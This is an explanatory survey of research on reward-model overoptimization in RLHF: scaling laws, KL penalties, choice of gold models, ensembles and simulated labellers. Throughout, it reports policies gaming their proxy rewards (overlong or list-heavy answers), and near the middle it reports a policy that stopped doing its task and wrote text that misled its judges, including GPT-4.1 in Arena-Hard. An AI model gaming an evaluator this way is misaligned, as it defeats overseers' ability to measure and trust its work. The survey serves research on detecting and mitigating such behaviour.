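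The KL formula for best-of-n gives an upper bound rather than the exact value, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Suppose a policy can give only two answers, each with probability one half. At most, best-of-n can always return the better one, so the true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the same answer rarely comes up twice among the n draws. For n = 60,000, the paper's simplest bound guarantees this only if every answer has a probability far below one in seven billion. Long answers easily meet that condition, but a short one such as "A sponge" may not. Any error would shift points along the horizontal axis and so change the fitted constants, but not the n at which the gold reward peaks.

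### What Gao and colleagues varied

The results are cleanest for proxy size. With the policy and the number of comparisons fixed, larger proxies gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization. The constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, and for reinforcement learning a single α worked for all sizes, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak gold reward for a proxy of a given size. They could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which is a practical drawback because it is the only reward a developer can see during real training.

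More comparisons also helped, but the constants varied less regularly with the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Larger proxies did not pass this threshold with less data, but Gao and colleagues warn that this result contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings and may be an artefact of their setup. Training on the same small set four times made no difference, whereas four times as much new data clearly helped.

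The researchers tried only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from optimization, since it started from better answers. The KL at which the gold reward peaked and the gap between proxy and gold rewards were almost the same for both, although one might expect a more capable policy to find the proxy's mistakes sooner. They acknowledge that two sizes are too few to rule out a trend.

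How PPO compares with best-of-n depends on whether the gold reward is plotted against KL or the proxy reward. As KL increases, PPO both improves the gold reward and overoptimizes more slowly than best-of-n. Best-of-n only selects among answers that the starting policy already gives, so its KL grows roughly with log n. Each PPO update starts from the previous one, and the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of updates. Because KL also includes policy changes unrelated to the reward, Gao and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use it to compare the amount of optimization between methods. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward. PPO at first got less gold reward than best-of-n for the same proxy reward, but its gold reward reached a higher peak.

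They also used the reinforcement learning law to estimate the benefit of retraining the proxy on fresh labels. If training consists of k rounds, each covering a distance of d/k, and the constants stay the same, the total gold reward is

k × R(d/k) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The extra term is βd log k. In the worked example, four rounds instead of one would raise the gold reward at d = 7.39 from 0.74 to 1.76. But because the formula has infinite slope at zero, the gain grows without limit as rounds are added. Gao and colleagues note that the formula can hold only up to some number of rounds, and they leave the experiment to future work.

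### The disputed KL penalty

Gao and colleagues' most surprising result was that, in their runs, the usual defence against overoptimization, a KL penalty, did not measurably raise the gold reward at any given KL, whatever its size. It did raise the proxy reward, so the gap between the two widened. A larger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, which had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments.

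They warn that this result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters", the settings researchers choose before training, and they mostly used the default settings for PPO. PPO also limits each update, which indirectly slows the growth of KL. They could not explain why this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

Lambert claims the opposite in his textbook, that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL. Some later experiments seem to support the penalty but do not settle the matter. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that a large enough penalty prevented the gold reward from falling but significantly reduced performance. Early stopping would produce the same pattern. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues that KL penalties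 may help only near the starting policy, because they do not identify where the reward model is reliable. A decisive test would compare gold rewards at equal KL across several penalties and PPO settings.

Gao and colleagues warn that the synthetic setting might not transfer to the real world, for instance because reward models are substantially correlated with one another. If the gold model shares a proxy's mistake, it rewards the mistake too, and the curve doesn't show that part of the overoptimization.

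### The same hump with other models and optimizers

Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with openly available models: a gold model of 7 billion parameters, proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion, and a policy of 1.4 billion. They reproduced the main trends for both best-of-n and PPO, but they compared only the shapes of the curves and did not refit the scaling laws. The decline in gold reward under best-of-n was hard to see until they flipped a quarter of the preference labels. Their largest n was 12,500, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. Running it on 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on a high-end GPU.

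Gao and colleagues had seen weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on test comparisons are equally robust to optimization. Coste and colleagues also found an exception to this when they trained five proxies that differed only in the random seed. The one with the highest test loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. A single proxy's curve may therefore depend partly on its random seed.

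*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found the rise and fall under PPO with another model family, using a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found it under most of the existing methods it tested, with three sizes of proxy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* found it in creative writing, where the gold model's rating of the policy in one run peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end.

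Some newer methods train the policy on comparisons without PPO. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared two versions of one such method on four datasets, using a gold model with 11 billion parameters. The offline version learned from a fixed set of answer pairs, while the online version kept generating new pairs from the current policy, which a proxy labelled. In both versions, the policy's win rate against a fixed rival, as judged by the gold model, first rose and then fell. The online version did better at equal KL and reached higher peaks, even though the researchers had tried many more settings for the offline version. The higher peaks do not depend on KL, so the objection to using KL to compare methods does not apply to them.

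Tang and colleagues also found evidence of what caused the decline. As online training continued, the proxy matched the gold model less and less often on the policy's new answers. They had trained the proxy on the original dataset, and the policy was moving away from that data.

### When there is no separate reward model

A direct alignment algorithm skips the reward model. It trains the policy to make the preferred answer in each recorded pair more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting policy. The policy's own probabilities in effect become the proxy. This might be expected to prevent overoptimization, since there is no separate model to exploit.

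In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that direct alignment algorithms also overoptimize. They used three of these algorithms (DPO, IPO and SLiC) to train policies of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. For each algorithm, they tried seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the policy near its starting point. With all three, performance rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. Under weaker constraints, performance was often best after only a quarter of the training data. It declined less with IPO, and at the largest size it declined little or not at all.

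Suppose, for example, a policy can give answers A, B and C, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. Training then only requires that the probabilities of A and B change by the same factor from the starting policy. A policy that splits its answers between A and B satisfies this, but so does one that almost always answers C, which nobody has judged.

The smallest policy declined soonest, whereas Gao and colleagues had found that policy size hardly mattered. The two results are compatible because a smaller policy in a direct alignment algorithm is also a smaller proxy, and smaller proxies also did worse in the original experiment.

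Rafailov and colleagues also tested the reinforcement learning law. They had no gold reward, so they used the share of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset. The law fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as √KL grows, but they don't show which formula describes the curve. They are too noisy to show much more, because each win rate came from 256 prompts and so has a standard error of about three percentage points.

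### How much data supports how much optimization

Gao and colleagues had no clean law for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL that the policy may use, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

While K is smaller than log M, more optimization helps, and the gain grows as √K. Once K exceeds log M, only more data can help. Developers should therefore let K grow with log M.

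The proof treats the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each limit has its own argument:

- **The limit from K.** The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards, so its average gain is zero. A policy that stays within K of it cannot concentrate enough on high-reward answers to gain more than σ√(2K).
- **The limit from M.** At most 2M answers appear in M comparisons, and the data contain no information about any others. The best possible result is to find the best of those 2M. The expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution is at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, which gives the square root of a logarithm.

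Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to these limits by using all M comparisons to compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, which reveals their full ranking. Since log √M is half of log M, the gain is within a constant factor of the upper limit.

Their experiment uses a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The number of comparisons runs from 600 to 300,000. For each trained proxy, they find the highest gold reward that best-of-n reaches for any n up to 8,192, and then fit a curve to ten such peaks. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, the fits are:

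| Formula | R² |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but it hardly distinguishes √log M from log M. With noisy labels, log M fits the smallest proxy slightly better, with an R² (the share of the variation that the curve accounts for) of 0.954 against 0.951 for best-of-n. With noise-free labels, √log M fits the two larger proxies better, and the difference is statistically significant but still small.

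The near-tie is unsurprising, because √log M is almost linear in log M between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, where log M rises only from 6.4 to 12.6. At ten points spaced as in the experiment, the R² between log M and √log M is about 0.998, so either formula would fit well even if the other were true.

The experiment also tests only half of the law, because Aouad and colleagues fit the dependence on M at the best n, chosen using the gold reward, but not the joint dependence on M and K. They add comparisons by increasing the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the benefit could come from the variety of prompts as much as from the number of comparisons. They do not train a policy. Besides best-of-n, they test giving more weight to high-scoring answers within a fixed pool, which imitates an ideal form of reinforcement learning. They list tests with policy training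 and human preferences as future work.

Their law also has no decline, because it describes the best gain the data allow, which levels off once K passes log M. They prove that this gain is achievable by using an ideal proxy that scores each answer by its expected gold reward given the data. Optimizing such a proxy never lowers the gold reward on average. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured comes from trained proxies that are worse than this ideal.

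### What a good fit shows about a law

A curve can fit the data closely and still leave the location of its peak, the most useful number, uncertain. The best-of-n curve from the worked example is d(0.6 − 0.12d). Between d = 0.5 and d = 3, it never differs by more than 0.06 from d(0.50 − 0.22 log d), which has the reinforcement learning form, and both curves rise to about 0.75. Yet the first peaks at a KL divergence of 6 nats and the second at 13. A developer would stop optimizing at very different points depending on which curve they used, and measurements of ordinary precision might not show which one fits better.

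Neither of Gao and colleagues' formulas can hold for all d, because both eventually fall without limit. A win rate cannot go below zero, and if a policy can give only finitely many answers, its average gold score cannot go below that of the worst answer. The formulas describe the part of the curve that the experiments covered and an unknown distance beyond it.

More data from the same setup would make the constants more precise, but would not show whether the formula holds for another gold model or another kind of proxy error. Even the initial rise depends on the proxies used in these experiments. Wahi's constructed example, in which the proxy's largest error is on the most common output, has no rise. Trained proxies evidently tend to be right about ordinary answers and wrong about unusual ones, which would explain why the hump recurs.

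Wang and colleagues write in their survey that the gap between proxy and true reward follows predictable functional forms, and that this "proves Goodhart's law", the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The experiments prove that trained reward models can fail in this way, and the replications make it reasonable to expect the hump in similar setups. Confirming the formulas would require a harder test, in which researchers fix both the form and the constants using one gold model, then predict the curve for a different gold model, or for human judges, before measuring it.

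## Choosing the gold standard

Researchers who choose a gold model also choose how much larger it is than the proxies, which model family it belongs to, what data it was trained on, and whether it returns a score, a verdict alone, or a verdict after written reasoning. All four choices affect which mistakes it shares with the proxies. The experiment counts shared mistakes as correct answers, so taking more measurements cannot reveal them.

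### How a shared error disappears

Let h be the score that people would give an answer. Let s be the error that the gold model and the proxy share, g the error that only the gold model makes, and p the error that only the proxy makes. Then

gold = h + s + g and proxy = h + s + p,

so proxy − gold = p − g. The experimenter can observe only this difference. The shared error has cancelled, and the gold model's own error looks like an error of the proxy.

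Suppose that a policy can give five equally likely answers of different lengths. The gold model adds two points to people's score for every hundred words beyond the first hundred, and the proxy adds three:

| Answer | Words | People | Gold | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 200 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 300 | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| D | 400 | 4 | 10 | 13 |
| E | 500 | 3 | 11 | 15 |

Best-of-n, again drawing without replacement, gives these averages:

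| n | Proxy | Gold | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4 | 7.4 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 12.8 | 9.8 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 14.0 | 10.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 14.6 | 10.8 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 15.0 | 11.0 | 3.0 |

The gold reward keeps rising as n increases, so the experimenter finds no overoptimization. By people's scores, overoptimization starts after n = 2, and from n = 4 the selected answers are worse than unselected ones. The proxy ranks all ten pairs of answers the same way as the gold model, but it matches people's ranking on only five of the nine pairs that people rate differently.

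The shared error can also reverse a comparison between proxies. A perfect proxy, whose scores match people's exactly, would return C at n = 5, which has a gold reward of 9. The proxy that overrates length returns E, which has a gold reward of 11, so it ranks above the perfect proxy. The counterpart in causal inference is congeniality bias.

Length is a realistic example. In other experiments with InstructGPT, Gao and colleagues had seen optimized policies give very long answers even where people would have preferred short ones. A gold model can detect this problem only if it does not overrate length in the same way. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, PPO against a single proxy produced long, repetitive answers that the proxy scored highly and the gold model scored poorly, so that gold model detected at least the extreme cases.

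### What the size gap is for

Experimenters usually pick a gold model larger than the proxies. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains that a small model imitating a large one may resemble a large model imitating people. Human preferences are probably too complex for any reward model to represent exactly, and using a proxy smaller than the gold model reproduces that limitation.

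A plausible mechanism supports the analogy. A proxy that cannot represent the true reward exactly can only approximate it, and training selects the approximation that best fits the starting policy's answers. Once the policy has changed, a different approximation would fit its new answers better, but even unlimited data from the starting policy would not produce it. Ackermann and colleagues demonstrate this with a true reward that is a bumpy mathematical function of two numbers and a reward model with only four hidden units. The policy's true reward first improved and then worsened, as the reward model became inaccurate around the policy's new actions. Because the true reward was a formula, similarities between two language models could not have caused this rise and fall.

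The size gap gives the proxy errors of its own (p) but does not remove shared ones (s). Two models of very different sizes can both overrate length if they learned from similar text. The design may also overstate how much a larger proxy helps. Gao and colleagues' gold model was only twice the size of their largest proxy, and both had the same architecture. A proxy with the gold model's size and architecture could in principle copy it exactly, including its mistakes. Larger proxies may therefore do better partly because they resemble the gold model more, an advantage they would not have if people supplied the labels.

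Researchers also reuse one another's gold models. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) takes its labels from the same gold model that Coste and colleagues used, citing the size gap as justification. Agreement between two studies that share a gold model is no evidence that a finding would hold with a different one.

### A gold judge that answers without reasoning

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov compared two kinds of proxy judge for creative writing. Answer-only judges read two stories and immediately output A or B, while reasoning judges write out their reasoning first. The gold judge, the 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes, is answer-only, so it took less compute to run.

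The gold judge was trained on 21,000 pairs of stories and matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then labelled about 21,800 pairs to train the proxy judges, Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The answer-only judges were trained to reproduce its verdicts directly, while the reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct verdict.

Next, the researchers used each proxy judge to train a policy, again a Qwen3 model, with online DPO. The proxy judge chose the better story from each newly written pair. The gold judge then compared stories from different runs and stages of training, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings. A lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

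Reasoning judges had higher static accuracy at every size. Yet policies trained by answer-only judges reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of the eight matched settings:

| Policy (parameters) | Judge (parameters) | Answer-only lead at peak (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
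| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The mean lead of 126 points corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero, but the intervals cover only the uncertainty from the finite set of comparisons. Each curve comes from one training run, so a different random seed could move the results further than the intervals suggest. By the end of training, the policies with answer-only judges had fallen an average of 60 points from their peaks, and those with reasoning judges had fallen 130.

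Even within one format, a more accurate judge did not always produce a better policy. An earlier checkpoint of a reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. Increasing the judge's size helped even when it was already larger than the policy. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, the best judge was the answer-only one with 14 billion, but among the reasoning judges, the one with 8 billion slightly beat the one with 14 billion.

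### Did the gold judge favour its own format?

The gold judge and the answer-only proxies share a model family, a verdict format and a training method, which Raychev and colleagues say could explain the result. As a policy's stories become less like the Reddit stories, the fine-tuned judges may revert to the preferences of the original Qwen3 models. If the answer-only models revert to the same preferences, the gold judge will favor whatever the answer-only proxies have rewarded. They did not test this, but they suggest comparing the gold judge with the original 32-billion-parameter model on early and late stories to see whether the two agree more as training goes on.

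Raychev and colleagues did have another model, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, judge some of the stories. It compared the peak policies on 40 prompts in each of two settings. The answer-only side won 42 of the 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%. Raychev and colleagues call this inconclusive, and it doesn't settle which side writes better, but it fits poorly with the size of the gold judge's preference. Leads of 135 and 269 points imply that the answer-only side should win about 69% and 82% of comparisons in the two settings. It won 43% and 63%, and both intervals exclude the implied figure. The researchers could have widened the gap by selecting each policy at its highest gold rating, which favours lucky measurements. A less consistent second judge could also have widened it by pulling every result towards 50%.

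The second judge was also an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it should have shared the gold judge's preference if all such models favored policies trained with answer-only judges. Its verdicts are therefore evidence against a bias shared by all answer-only judges, but there could still be one specific to this gold judge and the proxies trained on its labels. The paper's comparison of judges that had received no extra training points the same way. The policy trained with the reasoning judge reached a peak gold rating of 542, against 476 for the policy trained with the answer-only judge. A gold judge that simply rewarded the answer-only format should have ranked them the other way round.

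The gold ratings also reveal little about variety, because the gold judge received only two stories at a time. In the setting where policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the answer-only policy at its peak had the same opening line. Someone might like one of these stories but would notice the repetition after reading twenty.

Another experiment, on general questions, used a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model as the reference. Its results are inconclusive because its proxy judges had no extra training and the researchers could not reconstruct its exact figures.

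### The opposite ranking under a reasoning gold model

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with a gold judge that does reason. They chose gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and avoided Qwen3 because their proxy judges were Qwen3 models. The gold judge gave each answer a score from 0 to 9.

Policies trained with reasoning judges kept improving on the gold score, while every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended with a high proxy score and a falling gold score, regardless of the judge's size.

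In both studies, the winning proxies gave verdicts in the gold judge's own format. This seems to be strong evidence of format bias, but a further test by Liu and colleagues complicates it. Their successful reasoning judges were trained first to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then by reinforcement. Without the imitation step, the reasoning judges failed in the same way as the non-reasoning ones. Raychev and colleagues also trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement alone, and their gold judge produced no reasoning to imitate. The two studies therefore agree that reasoning judges trained only by reinforcement make poor teachers. The winning proxies in both studies were trained to directly imitate everything the gold judge wrote, whether a single letter or a page of reasoning.

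On this reading, Raychev and colleagues' ranking is probably due more to how the judges learned than to reasoning itself. The missing experiment would keep their stories, proxies and policies and replace only the gold judge with one that reasons.

Liu and colleagues also found a shared error in practice. When they read the answers with high gold scores, they discovered that the policy had stopped doing the task and was writing text that misled the judge. They saw this in more than 100 answers that they inspected. The gold curve alone would have made the training look successful. They rewrote the judge's instructions several times to warn against the trick, but the gold judge still gave these answers high scores. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark called Arena-Hard, where a policy with 8 billion parameters beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the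 time in creative writing. The proxy, the gold judge and the benchmark judge came from three different model families, so choosing a gold model from another family does not guarantee that its errors will be independent of the proxy's.

### The dispute over ensembles

Shared errors are also central to a disagreement about a popular remedy, the reward-model ensemble. Researchers train several proxies instead of one and combine their scores, hoping that if one proxy scores an answer too highly, the others will not.

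Coste and colleagues built their ensembles from proxies that started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. They tried combining the members' scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. If five members give scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, the mean is 3, the lowest is 2, and the variance is 4, so subtracting half the variance from the mean gives 1. The last two rules therefore discount the outlier, but if all five members wrongly give a 7, all three rules return 7.

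For best-of-n, the two cautious rules removed overoptimization in these tests. Taking the mean also removed it, except when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With proxies of 44 million parameters, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with the noisy ones. Under PPO, the cautious rules alone reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 removed it. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance much more. The benefit also held with 35% label noise, and the ensemble results stayed stable when PPO ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000.

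Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each version five times. This let them compare ensembles built from a single pretraining run with ensembles built from different runs. Two of their three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and holding a helpful dialogue, used human preference data. The third was summarizing news articles accurately.

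| | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Gold model with 7 billion parameters | People (two tasks); a dataset of factual consistency (one task) |
| Label noise | None, 25% or 35% random flips | Whatever the original labels contained |
| Judge of the results | The same gold model | A larger T5 model trained on the same data, and PaLM 2, which had not seen it |
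| Proxy sizes | 7 million to 1.3 billion | 220 million to 3 billion |
| Members differ in | Fine-tuning seed | Fine-tuning seed or pretraining seed |
| Largest n | 12,500 (8.4 nats) | 64 (3.2 nats) |
| Reinforcement learning | Usually 3,000 steps, tracked during training | 20,000 steps for most runs, with separate runs for each KL penalty |

Ensembles helped here too. When the largest proxies chose summaries by best-of-64, the win rate over the starting policy was 85.3% for a single proxy, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90.0% for one with separate pretraining. Under reinforcement learning, the type of ensemble could determine whether overoptimization occurred. With proxies of 770 million parameters, lowering the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 reduced the mean score from the larger T5 model from 1.66 to 1.56 for the ensemble with shared pretraining, but raised it from 1.85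 to 2.04 for the one with separate pretraining.

But some failures persisted with every ensemble. Dialogue policies began to answer in lists about half the time, although only about 8% of the answers in the human data were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. News summaries became shorter and dropped the numbers. All five members rewarded these changes, so a cautious rule had no disagreement to penalize. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement between members is useful near their training data, but that far from it the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

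Coste and colleagues got the better result with the less diverse kind of ensemble, so the source of diversity cannot explain it. The range of best-of-n cannot explain it either, because they tested much larger values of n. The range may matter for reinforcement learning, since Eisenstein and colleagues trained most policies for many more steps. The two results also partly agree, because Coste and colleagues did not eliminate overoptimization when they trained without a KL penalty.

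Label noise probably explains some of the rest. Random flips have no pattern that a policy could exploit, but they give each proxy slightly different errors. When Coste and colleagues added label noise, the ensemble members disagreed much more, and ensembling helped more. Human labels can also contain consistent biases, which every member will learn.

The choice of judge matters too. When PaLM 2 evaluated the policies from reinforcement learning, it revealed more reward hacking than the larger T5 model, which had learned from the same preference data as the proxies. Coste and colleagues' gold model was likewise tied to its proxies, since it had supplied all their labels. They describe the ensembles' sample answers as strong, yet one of them places Seattle's main airport about 70 miles east of the city. (It is about 14 miles to the south.)

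Eisenstein and colleagues also measured how shared pretraining distorts an evaluation. They used one of the largest proxies to pick the best of 64 summaries, then scored the chosen summaries with other proxies. Selection raised the reward by 2.2 points as measured by the first proxy, 2.0 as measured by proxies with the same pretraining, and 1.7 as measured by proxies with different pretraining. A gold model from the same pretraining run as the proxy is therefore likely to overstate the gain.

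Later work mostly supports the more cautious conclusion. The basic reason is a standard formula. If k members have errors with the same variance σ² and each pair has correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Five members cut the variance to 0.2σ² if their errors are independent, but only to 0.6σ² if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, no number of members can bring it below 0.5σ². *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that as an ensemble grows, the optimized policy approaches the best policy for the members' mean reward, including any bias they share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement among judges contains no information about an error they all share.

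*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, with several models judging its solutions. It checked the final answers against the known ones, which cannot share the judges' errors. The ensemble of judges made the reward smoother, but late in training accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, as also happened with a single judge.

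### One experiment, several gold models

The obvious safeguard is to repeat the whole experiment with several gold models, generating new labels, proxies, policies and scores each time. Very few studies do this. Raychev and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues each used a second judge, but only to rescore finished policies. Rescoring can expose a shared error in the evaluation, but it cannot show what the policies would have learned from a different gold model.

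Ackermann and colleagues come closest. Their method periodically retrains the proxy on its original comparisons, with more weight on those whose answers the current policy is likely to give. Their usual gold model was an 8-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3.1. They then repeated the summarization experiment with GPT-4.1 nano, a small general-purpose model, as both labeller and judge. The win rates against reference summaries were:

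| Method | Llama-based gold model | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| PPO | 62.9% | 57.0% |
| New method, two rounds | 71.4% | 62.9% |
| New method, three rounds | 73.6% | 70.4% |

The order is the same in both columns, but the gaps differ in size. The extra round adds about two percentage points under the first gold model and more than seven under the second. This is encouraging for the new method, but the repeat used only one small policy and one random seed. It also left out the rival methods from the main comparison, so it is unknown whether their ranks would have stayed the same.

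A check that takes fewer resources is to have each gold model score the policies trained under the others. A remedy that wins only under the gold model that supplied its labels has probably learned that model's peculiarities. The check still misses any error that all the gold models share. For example, it would have missed the misleading answers that Liu and colleagues reported if GPT-4.1 had been the second gold model.

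## How the gold standard is turned into preference labels

A gold model gives each answer a score, but a proxy reward model learns from choices between two answers. The experimenter therefore needs a rule that turns scores into choices. The simplest rule always prefers the answer with the higher gold score, which produces "hard labels". Gao, Schulman and Hilton used hard labels in the founding experiment, and Aouad and colleagues used them in most of their tests.

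Other rules let some labels contradict the gold score. The experimenter can draw each label from the Bradley-Terry probability, add random noise to both scores before comparing them, or flip a fixed share of the hard labels. Coste and colleagues flipped labels, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes random flipping as a standard protocol.

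These rules put the errors in different places. Suppose that the gold scores differ by 0.2 in one pair of answers and by 3 in another. The chance of a wrong label is then:

| Rule | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The higher score always wins | 0% | 0% |
| Draw from the Bradley-Terry probability | 45% | 5% |
| Add normal noise (standard deviation 1.25) to each score | 45% | 4% |
| Flip a quarter of the hard labels | 25% | 25% |

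All three noisy rules get about a quarter of the labels wrong, but random flips affect obvious choices as often as close ones. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that real disagreement, by contrast, rises with complex or ambiguous prompts.

B-Pref, a robotics benchmark, gives its simulated teachers more kinds of error, such as judging only the end of a clip, skipping pairs in which both clips are poor, and declaring ties. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies all five of B-Pref's errors to every comparison. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) argue that several of these errors do not suit text, because readers seldom judge an answer only by its ending.

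### AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators

An experimenter can also imitate a group of human labellers instead of adding noise to one gold model. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) did this with OpenAI's language models and compared the results with human data. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 demonstrations and used it to generate pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions. They then collected simulated and human choices between those answers and trained models on each set of labels using several methods. A thousand simulated labels cost $6, compared with $300 for labels from crowdworkers.

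In the simulation, a single GPT-4 prompt predicted people's choices about as well as another person did. A held-out person matched the majority vote of three others 66% of the time, and the simulation matched it 65% of the time. The paper attributes the 65% to a single GPT-4 prompt in one place and to a pool of 13 annotators in another. The best single prompt reached 68%.

But labels from the single prompt gave a misleading picture of optimization. As the proxy reward increased, the policies' win rate rose and then fell under human labels but kept rising under GPT-4's. GPT-4's labels also made best-of-1024 look much better than PPO, in strong disagreement with the human results.

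Dubois and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was too consistent. They measured variability, or how often a single annotation differed from the majority of others by the same kind of annotator. It was 35% for people but only 10% for the GPT-4 prompt. They then built a pool of 13 annotators from GPT-4, ChatGPT and an older model, Davinci003, with varied prompts. One GPT-4 prompt asked for a preference for long answers and another for short ones. The pool had a variability of 26%. Flipping a quarter of its labels raised this to 43%, and policies trained on the resulting labels overoptimized, as policies trained on human labels had.

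An appendix uses best-of-n to separate the effects of the two changes. Without flips, the win rate kept rising with n, whether the labels came from the single prompt or the pool. The decline came mainly from the flips, which produced it even with the single prompt, though it was strongest with flips and the pool together. Dubois and colleagues chose the 25% flip rate because it was the smallest they tested that produced overoptimization. They therefore tuned the simulator to show the decline, so it cannot count as a successful prediction.

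The figures also suggest that random noise only partly explains the human result. By simple interpolation, a flip rate of about 13% would match human variability, but even a rate of 17.5% did not produce a decline. Human labels may contain consistent biases that the simulated ones lack.

The comparison of methods is a better test, because nobody tuned the simulator to reproduce it. The win rates against Davinci003, with simulated labels and judges or with human ones, were:

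| Method | Simulated | Human |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (fine-tuning on best-of-n answers) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 52,000 demonstrations | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 demonstrations (the starting policy) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred answers | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings match, is 0.94 for these six because one pair of neighbours swaps places. It rises to 0.98 when ready-made models such as GPT-4 are included, whose two win rates differ only in who judged them. The two swapped models learned only from demonstrations, not from preference labels. The four methods that learned from preferences kept the same order, which would happen by chance once in 24 times. This is encouraging, but it is a small sample for a claim that rankings transfer.

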